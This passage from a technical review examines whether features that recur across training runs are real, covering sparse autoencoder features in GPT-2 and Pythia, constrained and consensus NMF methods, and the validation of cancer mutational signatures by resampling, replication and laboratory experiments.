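| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

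One unstable feature responded to words that start with "Tor", while one stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Much of this shift from word fragments to phrases occurs among the least stable features. Explanations mention phrases five times as often for features that return in 5% to 10% of runs as for features that return in less than 5%. Word fragments are therefore more typical of features that almost never recur than of those that recur occasionally.

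GPT-5 could distinguish the most stable features from the least stable fairly well using only their explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues showed it the explanations of 50 stable and 50 unstable features, labelled 0 and 1, without telling it what the labels meant. It then labelled 100 new explanations with 88% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 would be less reliable for filtering a whole dictionary, where stable features outnumber unstable ones by about five to one. If it were 88% accurate on both groups, about 42% of the features it labelled unstable would be stable. The test also left out features between the two extremes.

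### Subspaces that recur

Unstable features seldom return individually, but the space they span does. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated the size of this space by its effective rank, a count of directions that is higher when the features use them more evenly. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, once these are scaled to sum to one. Ten equally used directions give an effective rank of 10, while two directions with singular values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, unstable features had an effective rank of about 500, compared with about 620 for equally large samples of stable features.

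They then applied the subspace comparison described earlier to the unstable features. The 500 main directions from one run captured another run's unstable features nearly as well as the second run's own main directions did. This evidence is limited, because 500 dimensions are most of the space, and a random subspace of that size would capture 65% of any set of features by chance.

A second test shows more clearly that the unstable features occupy a region of their own. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to identify unstable features from their directions alone. They measured its performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged features that are unstable) and recall (the share of unstable features that are flagged). F1 was 0.73 for features that never returned and 0.67 for those that returned in at most 10% of runs. Flagging every feature would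 give an F1 of about 0.2 at most. The scores hardly changed when they applied a classifier trained on one run to another run, so the region itself is reproducible.

They conclude that different runs often choose different axes within the same region, as in their experiment with artificial features that share a plane. Ghosh and colleagues also interpret the results as a sign of ambiguous axes rather than noise. But the runs would also span the same region if, for example, it contained 50,000 distinct directions for word fragments and each run learned a random 1,600 of them. Each direction would then return in only about 3% of runs, like the rare features discussed earlier.

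Pooling the unstable features from all 96 runs could help decide between these accounts. If runs select from a fixed list, each direction in the example would appear about three times in the pool, almost unchanged. If the axes can rotate freely, the pooled directions should be spread more smoothly. Both processes may occur in the same dictionary.

A shared region also complicates the removal test. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a group of features may together represent one curved structure, in which case one feature is a poor guide to the group's importance. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of unstable features, and most of these sets would include only part of any such group. Removing whole groups of related features would test this idea better.

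Stable features were also much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the dictionary for the next layer. This result adds little, because a feature that rarely recurs when the autoencoder is retrained on the same layer is unlikely to appear in a dictionary for a different layer.

### A transformer that has learned nothing

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable across a wide range of cosine cutoffs. The automatic explanations did not reveal this difference, since features of the untrained model could still have high detection scores.

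Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already found this problem with explanations in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They sampled 100 features per autoencoder, had a language model explain them, and tested whether it could use the explanations to recognise the tokens that activate each feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. These scores differed more in the smallest models.

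They also gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time. Explanation scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that features in random networks are easy to explain because word vectors are consistent. An untrained transformer still starts from the same vector whenever a word occurs, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

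Random layers can preserve this structure. If an activation vector is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are nonzero, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which keeps the same sparse z but replaces the directions in D with those in WD. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks with nonlinear layers may even make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open whether this or the preservation of existing sparsity matters more in transformers.

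Token entropy did differ between trained and randomised models. In trained models, the features of later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in randomised models they mostly kept responding to one or a few. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average explanation score does not show that the features reflect anything learned, but they do not claim that autoencoders miss what trained models have learned.

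Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by restricting either the directions or the activation patterns of autoencoders to random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Directions fixed at random would differ with every seed, so a stability test should detect a dictionary that uses them, even though its explanations look good.

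The experiment with the untrained GPT-2 shows that the text, the architecture and the autoencoder's training are not enough to make many features stable. For the Bayesian calculation at the start, this suggests that P(stable | artefact) is low for artefacts that an untrained network can produce, but not necessarily for those that arise only in a trained model. For example, an untrained network has no learned direction for "starts with S", so the experiment cannot test whether an absorption error recurs.

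Despite the collapse, unstable features may still describe something real about the input. The results of Heap and colleagues suggest that many features in random networks respond to the identity of each word, which is real information. If the same is true of the untrained GPT-2, its features captured real information even though they failed to recur.

Random weights also change the general shape of the activations, which could account for some of the difference in stability. Delisle and Tan showed that a trained model's activations often have most of their variance along a single direction, and an untrained model's may not. Heap and colleagues found that random models whose weight statistics matched those of trained models resembled them more closely than models with their initial weights did, so repeating the stability test with matched weights would be a stricter control. Researchers could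 also train autoencoders on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the trained model's activations, much as M3C does with tumour data.

### Interpretable features found in one run

The main objection to discarding unstable features is that some of them seem to represent something specific. Paulo and Belrose generated explanations for every feature in two dictionaries for Pythia-160M, and these explanations scored 0.72 on average. Features that recurred in more of their nine runs had higher scores on average, but a significant fraction of the features found in only one run also scored well.

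One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its counterpart in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it, and a vague explanation about characters inside longer words that scored 0.56. Another feature responded to "the" and other common words in legal language. Its explanation scored 0.91, and its cosine similarity with its counterpart was 0.27. Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs for the contrast between their scores, so the pairs show that some features with high-scoring explanations lack a close counterpart, but not how common such features are.

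Unstable features have little effect on average, which is a good reason to leave them out of a summary of what a dictionary mostly does but a weaker reason to ignore any particular one. A feature for court citations could matter a lot in legal text and still barely change an average over ordinary web pages. Matching stable and unstable features by frequency does not solve this, because the average still combines a few important features with many unimportant ones.

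A good explanation is not strong evidence for the feature either, because features of random networks also get high explanation scores. A more direct test would remove the citation feature and measure the model's predictions on court citations only. If the predictions did not change, it would be hard to argue that the model uses the feature. If they became worse, other runs would have missed a feature that the model uses, which would be a limitation of those runs.

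### Predicting stability from a single run

Measuring reappearance requires several training runs, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Lim and colleagues therefore tried to predict it from six statistics available after one run. They fitted a logistic regression to Pythia-70m features that matched in both other runs or in neither, leaving out the rarest, and tested it on held-out features.

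The reported AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. If two stable features score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unstable ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the stable feature scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All six statistics together reached 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone.

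| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | Loss if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Average cosine with the ten nearest features in the same dictionary | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Extra error when the feature is removed, on tokens where it is active | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | Average strength when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
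| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which the feature is active | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | Constant added to the feature's input | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Reconstruction contribution predicts stability well on its own but adds almost no predictive power to the other five measures. It overlaps with mean activation, because removing a feature of strength z typically adds about z² to the error. It is still relevant to the objection about rare features, because it is measured only on tokens where a feature is active. Lim and colleagues do not state the direction of the relationship, but stable features probably contribute more, given their higher strengths in GPT-2. If so, unstable features matter less even where they are active, and not just because they are rare.

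The classifier fitted on Pythia-70m also worked on other models. It scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.852 for a classifier fitted on that model's own features. On GPT-2 small it initially scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as widely there and dominated the classifier's predictions. After Lim and colleagues rescaled each statistic to its range in GPT-2, the score rose to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier fitted on GPT-2 itself.

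The classifier transferred less well between training lengths. When fitted after 50 million tokens, it scored at most 0.697 on the same model's features after a billion tokens. Obtaining the labels still requires training several autoencoders once, preferably for about as long as the one to be tested. All these tests used TopK autoencoders.

### Why do crowded features recur?

Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because every run should have to find an isolated direction, while different runs could settle on different directions in a crowded region. The result raised the suspicion that cosine matching favours crowded features, since a feature with many directions around it could pass the cutoff of 0.7 by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart.

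In their first check, they rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which preserves the angles within that dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the first. No feature then had a match above 0.7, so they labelled the best-matching features as stable, keeping the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501. Crowded features therefore do not match an arbitrary dictionary more closely than other features do. But the rotation also moves the other run's crowded regions away from those of the first, so this check cannot detect wrong matches within a region that both runs share.

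The second check tests for wrong matches by comparing when features are active. The activations of stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their matches, but at most 0.03 with those of the second-best match in the other run or the nearest neighbour in the feature's own dictionary. The correlation between matched features was highest in the most crowded tenth of features, where wrong matches would be most likely, at 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. When Lim and colleagues also required an activation correlation of at least 0.5 with both matches, the AUROC was still 0.872.

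They discuss two explanations. One is that crowded regions hold important concepts, which every run learns features for, while isolated features arise by chance from the starting values. The other follows from the recurring subspaces. If every run covers the same region, some feature will always lie close enough to count as a match, even if it is not the same feature. The activation check is strong evidence against the second explanation, because a direction that was merely nearby would not be active on the same tokens.

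This does not refute Gerasimov and colleagues' account of unstable features, because the check concerns features that had matches. Unstable features can also share a region without being close to one another. For example, among 1,600 random directions in 500 dimensions, each direction's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour is only about 0.15.

The first explanation fits the evidence better, but one half of it has more support than the other. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, common groups received more learned features than rare ones, so crowding may partly reflect how common a family of concepts is. An isolated feature could then represent a rare concept without close relatives rather than being an accident. Lim and colleagues also did not measure importance by removing features from the language model and observing how its predictions changed.

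Crowding could even result from an error that every run shares. If the features for "short" and "small" both absorb the direction for "starts with S", as "short" did in the earlier example, their cosine is 0.5 even when the words have nothing else in common. Both features would look crowded and could recur in every run with the same mistake. Researchers could test this by removing the shared component from crowded features and checking whether crowding still predicts stability.

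## Does making runs agree make their factors more credible?

Analysts can usually make disagreeing runs agree by starting every run from the same values, adding a constraint that leaves fewer solutions, or merging many runs into one result. All three raise stability, but stability is evidence that a factor is real only when real factors are more stable than artefacts. If a change makes both perfectly stable, the ratio P(stable | real) / P(stable | artefact) falls to 1, and a factor's stability no longer raises the probability that it is real.

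### Starting every run from the same place

Nonnegative double singular value decomposition (NNDSVD) is a widely used fixed start for NMF. A singular value decomposition writes X as a sum of terms, each a column multiplied by a row. All terms after the first normally contain negative entries, which NMF does not allow. Syed, Qazi and Gillis (2018) explain in *Improved SVD-based Initialization for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization using Low-Rank Correction* that NNDSVD splits each column and row into its positive and negative parts. It multiplies the two positive parts together and the two negative parts together, and starts the factor from whichever product is larger. *Initialization for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) points out that the method involves no randomness. A hundred runs will therefore agree perfectly, but only because they all repeat the same calculation.

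The earlier matrix X = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] shows how arbitrary the result can be. The first SVD term gives the starting factor (1, 1). The second has the column (1, −1) and the row (1, −1), so its positive and negative parts are equally large. NNDSVD takes the negative parts in a tie, which gives the starting factor (0, 1). The standard NMF updates multiply each entry by a number, so a zero stays zero. Every run therefore ends with the factors (2, 1) and (0, 1), which make the first sample pure and the second a mixture. The factors (1, 0) and (1, 2) make the second sample the pure one and fit equally well, so nothing in the data favours either solution.

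Syed and colleagues compared NNDSVD with two similar methods that also give fixed starts, one of them their own. After 100 updates on photographs of faces at rank 60, the relative errors were 17.8% for NNDSVD and 17.1% and 15.9% for the others. On fingerprints at rank 25, they were 31.6%, 30.1% and 31.1%. They concluded that the runs were approaching different solutions, and they recommend trying several starts and keeping the best result. In both cases, an analyst who used only NNDSVD would have seen perfect agreement between runs on the solution with the highest error of the three.

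A fixed start may also fail to give the same factors on new data. *Localized semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (LocaNMF) of widefield calcium imaging data* (Saxena, Kinsella and colleagues, 2020) factorised videos of activity across the surface of the mouse brain. Plain NMF gave different components with each random start. Starting from the regions of a brain atlas removed this variation, but the components from different recording sessions were still not comparable.

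### Tying factors to outside knowledge

LocaNMF also starts from the atlas, but it assigns each component to one atlas region and limits how far the component can spread beyond it. In the main analysis, at least 80% of each component had to lie inside its region. Components from sessions on different days matched closely. The constraint itself produces some of this agreement, because two components confined mostly to the same small region will tend to overlap whatever the brain is doing. LocaNMF also recovered the true components in simulated data, but each of those was centred on an atlas region, so the simulated data were built to fit the constraint.

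The number of components the constraint adds is more informative. To reproduce 99% of the variance in the denoised videos, plain NMF needed 188 components on average, LocaNMF needed 205, and a strict version that allowed no spread outside the atlas regions needed 452. If brain activity did not follow the atlas, even LocaNMF's loose constraint should have required many more components than plain NMF, so the regions seem to be roughly right but their exact boundaries wrong.

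This does not show that every component is a separate unit. In one recording, a singular value decomposition found a single pattern covering two distant regions. LocaNMF's constraint forced it to split this pattern into two components, whose activity over time had a correlation of 0.79.

Saxena and colleagues also used the components to predict the position of the mouse's paws. The components explained 29% of the variation in position, compared with 22% for the average activity of each region. The comparison did not include plain NMF, which might have done as well because it preserves just as much of the variance. Maps of the correlations between regions were also more alike in two sessions from one mouse than in sessions from different mice. This difference is harder to attribute to the constraint, because every mouse had the same atlas and the atlas alone could not have produced it.

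In *GRiNCH*, Lee and Roy (2021) tested a constraint against data that the factorisation had not used. They factorised counts of how often pieces of a chromosome touch one another, to find domains whose parts interact mainly with each other. Their constraint favours similar factor values for nearby pieces. With the constraint, NMF produced domain boundaries with more binding sites for CTCF, a protein known to collect at such boundaries, than it did without it. They also compared eight methods of finding domains. Methods that did well on boundary proteins were often less stable when the resolution or the amount of data changed, so choosing the most stable method could have meant choosing worse boundaries. GRiNCH was among the better methods on both criteria.

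### Building directions from the data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) constrains the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for vision models. It reduces the activations to 32,000 cluster centres and requires every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of these centres, with no negative weights. A relaxed version lets each direction deviate from such an average by a limited amount. The constraint is meant to prevent directions that point away from all the data.

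They compared this design with ordinary autoencoders and two relatives of NMF, using the same activations from the image model DINOv2. Semi-NMF allows negative entries in the factors but not in the strengths. Convex NMF adds the constraint that each factor is an average of data points. In the table, stability is the average cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one across runs, for dictionaries of 2,000 features trained from four seeds. The last column comes from a separate test with known objects.

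| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Accuracy on known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| ReLU with L1 | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The NMF methods were far more stable than the ordinary autoencoders but reconstructed the activations much less well. The archetypal autoencoder was as stable as the NMF methods and reconstructed the activations almost as well as the ordinary autoencoders.

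For the test with known objects, Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of collages, with four objects from a fixed list in each collage. They gave each dictionary as many features as there were objects on the list and measured how accurately the best single feature indicated whether an object was present. If the four objects are always different, answering "absent" every time scores 56% with nine objects and 80% with 20, so most of the scores in the table are unimpressive. The score of 0.94 is much better, and is good evidence for the archetypal design because the test does not depend on stability. Convex NMF had the highest stability in the table (0.933, before rounding) and the lowest accuracy.

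A second test measured how closely the dictionary's directions matched the directions a classifier uses to recognise each type of image. For the model ConvNeXt, with about 32,000 features, the average similarity rose from 0.17 for TopK to 0.56 for the most relaxed archetypal version. But with 512 features, that version scored 0.12 and TopK scored 0.17. The test may also favour the archetypal constraint, because a classifier's direction for rabbits probably points towards the activations of rabbit images, as some cluster centres do.

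The stability gain may be partly artificial. In the published code, each feature starts at its own cluster centre, in the same order in every run, so runs that share their centres also start from the same dictionary. The archetypal directions are also more concentrated. The stable rank that Fel and colleagues report implies that about 17% of these directions' total squared length lies along one direction, compared with 0.7% for TopK, so even unrelated features would tend to look more alike. Giving each run its own cluster centres and subtracting the similarity expected by chance would show how much of the gain remains.

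The method has not yet worked well on language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Putting features in order

In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the data from its first feature alone, from its first two, from its first three, and so on. The loss is a weighted average of the reconstruction errors. This should put the most useful features first and leave fewer ways for runs to differ.

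Wang and colleagues present a theorem that minimising this loss recovers the true dictionary exactly when that dictionary is unique, but this is not true in general. Suppose two equally common features have a cosine of 0.8, and each sample contains exactly one of them with strength 1. The true dictionary has no error when both features are available, but at the stage where only the first is available, it misses half the samples, for an average error of 0.5. A single direction halfway between the two features has an error of 0.1 on every sample at both stages. If the stages have equal weight, the true dictionary has a loss of 0.25 and the halfway direction has a loss of 0.1. Every run that minimised the loss would therefore agree on a direction that matches neither feature. Wang and colleagues do acknowledge that a wrongly specified order can suppress valid solutions.

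On artificial data with 100 true features of very unequal frequency, ordering raised average similarity to the true features from 0.48 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder to 0.81, and also improved reconstruction. Agreement between seeds rose much less, from 0.57 to 0.66. The ordinary runs matched one another better than they matched the true features, so agreement is not always a lower bound on accuracy. If their errors had been independent, we would expect agreement of only about 0.48², or 0.23. The same calculation for the ordered runs gives 0.81², or 0.66, which matches the observed agreement.

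In a second experiment, with 32 features, ordering did not improve agreement between runs and made reconstruction worse. On Gemma-2-2B, ordered dictionaries were less stable overall than Matryoshka dictionaries, which impose a looser order on groups of features. The ordered dictionaries were more stable only in their earlier features.

Wang and colleagues also trained pairs of ordered autoencoders with the same seed but on different text. The autoencoders in each pair had an average similarity of about 0.8, and their features were in almost the same order. This seems to be because the later features hardly moved from their starting values, so much of the agreement existed before training.

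The same problem complicates a test of completeness. When Wang and colleagues added features from a dictionary of 65,536 to one of 4,096, 34% of the added features supplied missing information in the ordered design, compared with 74% for BatchTopK. The lower percentage could mean that the small ordered dictionary was more complete, or that many features in the large one had barely trained.

### Shrinking the dictionary

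A penalty on the size of an autoencoder's weights can also make runs agree. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* added one to TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M. The share of live features that recurred across runs, under a strict rule covering both encoder and decoder, rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40 the penalty reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of recurring features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

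The penalised features also seemed better for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. Success rose from 6.3% to 13.0% of attempts. However, these rates include only features for which a language model could produce a valid explanation, which were all 300 sampled without the penalty but only 185 of 300 with it. If the other 115 counted as failures, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The study suggests that most of the benefit may come from finding a suitable dictionary size. Training an unpenalised dictionary with about 1,700 features would test this directly, but the study did not do so.

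### Combining runs

Kotliar and colleagues introduced consensus NMF in 2019, in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*. The analyst runs NMF many times at one rank, scales all the factors to the same length and pools them. For example, 100 runs at rank 10 give 1,000 factors. The method discards factors that lie far from their nearest neighbours and sorts the rest into ten clusters. The gene-by-gene median of each cluster becomes a consensus factor. The method then holds these factors fixed and recalculates their strengths in each cell.

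In simulations with known programmes of gene activity, Kotliar and colleagues found that the method accurately recovered the programmes that define cell types and those for activities such as responding to the environment, and that it also recovered their proportions in each cell. This supports the method independently of stability. Taking medians should reduce errors that differ between runs, but it cannot remove errors that all runs share.

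Taking a consensus across runs can also hide ambiguity. In the two-by-two example, the first factor can be (1, t) for any t from 0 to 0.5. If runs end at evenly spread values of t, the median of 100 runs will usually be within 0.05 of 0.25. Two analysts using different seeds would then report nearly the same factor, close to (4, 1), although anything from (1, 0) to (2, 1) fits the data. Taking the median makes the consensus reproducible, so the spread of the individual runs needs to be reported with it.

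Analysts also use agreement between runs to choose the rank. *Epigenetic modulation of stromal cell states underpins pathological tissue niches*, a study of Crohn's disease, chose 17 programmes by weighing stability against reconstruction error. *Single-cell lineage tracing in tumor organoids identifies expansion states*, a study of lung cancer, tried ranks from 4 to 12 and chose 5, which had the highest stability score and gave interpretable programmes. It had first removed mitochondrial and ribosomal genes to keep technical patterns from dominating the factors. The researchers used biological knowledge rather than restarts to exclude these patterns, which could well have been stable.

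Gerasimov and colleagues combined sparse autoencoders in a similar way. They went through the features of up to 96 dictionaries and added each one to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already there was below 0.7. They then estimated how often each pooled feature reappeared, initialised a new autoencoder with the 16,384 most frequent ones, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

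The new dictionary had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. Giving more weight in the loss to directions with little variance also reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse. A dictionary built from the least frequent features did worse than one started at random and trained for just as long, though those features may still be useful additions to a dictionary.

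On other tests, the pooled dictionary was about as good as an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Its best single features identified known concepts slightly more accurately (0.673 against 0.656), and its explanations scored higher (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information from the model (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). Brief training made some features less reproducible again, which suggests that less stable directions help reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore showed that pooling can improve stability with little loss in performance, but not that the selected features are more real.

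### Stability as a target

The pooled dictionary is stable because its makers selected stable features, and the rank in the lung cancer study was chosen partly because it had the highest stability score. A high score then mostly confirms that the selection worked. The same applies to training objectives that favour agreement. The more directly a method is designed to produce stability, the more its factors need other evidence, such as the known objects in the archetypal test or the CTCF sites in the chromosome data. A constraint that is true of the data can also provide this support, because it rules out wrong solutions and not just alternative ones.

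Making runs agree can still be worthwhile without such support. Song and colleagues argue that researchers can reuse one another's work on features that recur. Saxena and colleagues point out that comparing brain activity across animals requires corresponding components. A decomposition chosen by convention from several valid ones can serve both purposes.

A shared convention cannot support a conclusion already built into it. LocaNMF forces its components to be local, so its results are not evidence that brain activity is local, though they can show that two sessions from the same mouse are unusually alike. Likewise, two laboratories that start from the same pooled dictionary can compare what a feature does in different texts or tasks, but finding the feature in both trained autoencoders would not be an independent replication.

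## What evidence beyond repeated starts can show that a factor is real?

Restarts change only the starting values, so ruling out other explanations requires changing something else. Resampling the data can show that a factor does not depend on chance variation in the measurements or on a few samples. Independent data can show that it is not specific to one set of patients or one laboratory. Retraining a language model can show that a feature is not an accident of a single training run. An experiment that adds or removes a supposed cause can test whether that cause has the expected effect, which recurrence alone cannot do.

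Researchers studying mutational signatures in cancer, for example, have tested NMF factors with resampling, data from new patients and experiments on living cells.

### How NMF extracts mutational signatures

Different causes of mutation leave different patterns in DNA. Ultraviolet light, for example, mostly changes the base C to T. There are six types of single-base change, and the neighbouring base on each side can be any of four, which gives 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 categories. Researchers count each tumour's mutations in each category and put the counts into a matrix X with 96 rows and one column per tumour.

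NMF then approximates X by WH. Each column of W is a signature, which gives the share of its mutations in each category. H gives the number of mutations each signature contributed to each tumour. If a signature contributed 2,000 mutations to a tumour and 10% of its mutations fall into one category, it accounts for 200 mutations in that category.

*Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor* (Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues, 2022) presents software that combines restarts with resampling. By default, it tries every rank from 1 to 25 and runs NMF 100 times at each. Before each run, it replaces every mutation count with a random draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the observed count. A count of 4 typically varies by about 2, and a count of 400 by about 20. This imitates the chance variation expected if the same processes produced the mutations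 again.

The software matches signatures across runs with the Hungarian algorithm and averages each group of matches into a consensus signature. It measures the stability of a signature by its silhouette,

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance between copies of the signature in different runs, and b is the average distance to copies of the most similar other signature. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.20, the silhouette is 0.90. If b is only 0.04, it falls to 0.50, although the copies agree with one another just as well. Two real signatures that resemble each other therefore score lower than two distinct ones.

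For whole genomes, a rank counts as stable if the average silhouette is above 0.80 and no signature has a silhouette below 0.20. The software then chooses the smallest stable rank that fits the data about as well as the largest stable rank, even if another rank is more stable.

### How well does resampling work?

Islam and colleagues compared their software, SigProfilerExtractor, with 13 other tools on more than 60,000 artificial genomes with known signatures. They counted a signature as correct if its cosine similarity with a true one was at least 0.90. The 0.7 cutoff common for sparse autoencoders would be too low for nonnegative signatures, as explained earlier. On the hardest noise-free datasets, which had at least 25 signatures, SigProfilerExtractor had an F1 score of about 0.90, and every other tool scored below 0.80.

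Another test estimates how often artefacts pass. Islam and colleagues made 20 datasets with 30 true signatures each and added 10% random noise. SigProfilerExtractor reported about 430 signatures, of which three were false, and missed more than a quarter of the 600 true ones. One competing tool reported 1,819 false signatures on the same data.

Making so few errors is impressive, but the noise in the test was random. The test did not include sequencing errors shared by many tumours, as a faulty machine might produce, so it does not show how often that kind of artefact would pass. It also does not isolate the value of the stability rule. SigProfilerExtractor also did better when Islam and colleagues gave the tools the correct rank, so much of its advantage came from the factorisation itself.

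A different simulation shows that a wrong answer can be extremely stable even under resampling. In *Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis*, Pancotti, Rollo and colleagues (2023) ran SigProfilerExtractor on artificial tumours made from 11 known signatures. Six of the signatures were nearly flat across the 96 categories, and the other five had sharper peaks but resembled one another.

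| Tumours | Runs that found all 11 signatures | Average stability | Stability of the least stable signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 of 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 0 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

With 500 tumours, the software probably merged similar signatures into a few blends, which had high silhouettes because they were easy to tell apart. With 10,000 tumours, it usually separated the true signatures, but these are alike, so the silhouettes were lower. An analyst who trusted the more stable result would have chosen the blends over the true signatures.

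The simulated tumours may be harder to factorise than real ones. Pancotti and colleagues drew a random contribution from every signature for every tumour, so almost every tumour contained all of them. A unique factorisation requires each factor to be absent from some samples, and real tumour data probably meet this condition more often.

Poisson resampling also keeps every tumour in every run, unlike the subsampling method of Monti and colleagues, which leaves some samples out. A single unusual tumour can therefore influence all 100 runs. SBS94, one of the signatures that Islam and colleagues discovered, was strong in only one colorectal cancer and weaker in eight others.

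### Testing factors on new patients

Islam and colleagues found four new signatures in 4,643 cancer genomes and 19,184 exomes (the protein-coding part of the genome), then looked for the same signatures in independent data.

| Signature | Found in | Independent data with the signature | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS92 | Bladder cancers | 88 samples of normal bladder lining | 0.98 |
| SBS93 | Stomach cancers | 552 oesophageal cancers | 0.88 |
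| SBS94 | Nine colorectal cancers | None | – |
| SBS95 | 29 of 109 liver cancers | None | – |

SBS92 has the strongest support. It was nine times as common in bladder cancers from people who had smoked as in those from people who had not, and the ratio in normal bladder tissue was three to one. The factorisation had no information about smoking, so this link is evidence beyond the pattern's recurrence. SBS95 was neither replicated nor linked to anything else, and Islam and colleagues classified it as a possible artefact.

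A failed replication can also mean that the new data are too weak. Islam and colleagues found the signature SBS92 in whole genomes, but it had not appeared in an earlier set of bladder cancer exomes. When they kept only the exome portion of their genomes and repeated the analysis, the signature disappeared, because most samples probably had fewer than 15 of its mutations left. Its absence from the earlier exomes was therefore not evidence against it.

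A stable NMF result can fail on new patients. In *A recurrent cancer-associated fibroblast/TGF-beta/endothelial barrier direction is associated with immune exclusion*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) factorised measurements from 4,086 spots in four slices of bladder tumours. Across 30 random starts at rank 5, the cophenetic correlation was 0.990 and the median cosine between matched factors was 0.960. Yet a spot's strongest factor depended almost entirely on which slice it came from (Cramér's V was 0.944 on a scale from 0 to 1).

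One factor corresponded to a barrier of connective tissue and blood vessels, and another to tumour cells short of oxygen. The two seemed to exclude each other in the four slices used for all 30 restarts. About a quarter of the spots scored high on each factor, so about 255 spots would have scored high on both by chance, but only three did. The correlation between the factors was −0.375. When Wu and colleagues applied the factors to 22 slices from another study, with 103,011 spots, the correlation was 0.928.

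Wu and colleagues concluded that the barrier pattern itself did recur, because all 22 slices showed the expected association with three groups of genes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because their direct barrier score is the average of those three groups, so some of the association comes from how the score is calculated.

### Artefacts that recur in many tumours

Replication in a second dataset cannot remove an error that both datasets share, such as one caused by a common sequencing method. COSMIC, the Catalogue of Somatic Mutations in Cancer, keeps a reference list of signatures. Most of them came from 2,780 cancer genomes, and researchers checked their stability and reproducibility on further genomes and exomes, according to COSMIC's *Human Cancer Signatures*. According to *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer*, the extraction usually involved 1,024 NMF runs,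 and researchers chose the rank based on stability and accuracy.

Despite these checks, Pancotti and colleagues counted 19 possible sequencing artefacts among the 79 signatures in version 3.3 of the catalogue. If all 19 labels are right, about 24% of the catalogue is artefacts. Another 19 signatures had neither an experimentally confirmed cause nor a statistical link to one. The 24% shows that artefacts can survive an extraction designed to find stable factors. It does not show how likely an artefact is to be stable, because nobody knows how many unstable artefacts researchers discarded.

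Evidence from outside the factorisation can reveal artefacts. COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2025) lists the signature SBS48 as a possible artefact because it came from samples that researchers later excluded for poor sequencing quality.

### Producing a signature in the laboratory

In *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019) exposed human stem cells to 79 known or suspected causes of cancer, including simulated sunlight, and looked at the mutations that followed. After each treatment they grew new colonies from single cells, so that sequencing a colony would show the mutations of one cell. They sequenced 324 colonies in total.

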